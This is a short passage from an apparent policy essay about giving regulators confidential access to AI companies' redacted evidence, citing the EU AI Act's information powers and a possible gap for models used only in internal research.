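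Giving every official a chatbot would not have revealed the redacted evidence. A law could give a specialist body the right to read it in confidence, much as bank supervisors read banks' records, without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. The EU's AI Act partly does this by letting the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, and access to them, in order to evaluate them. But that power may not cover models that a company uses only in its own research, even though this use is the most likely to speed up AI development.
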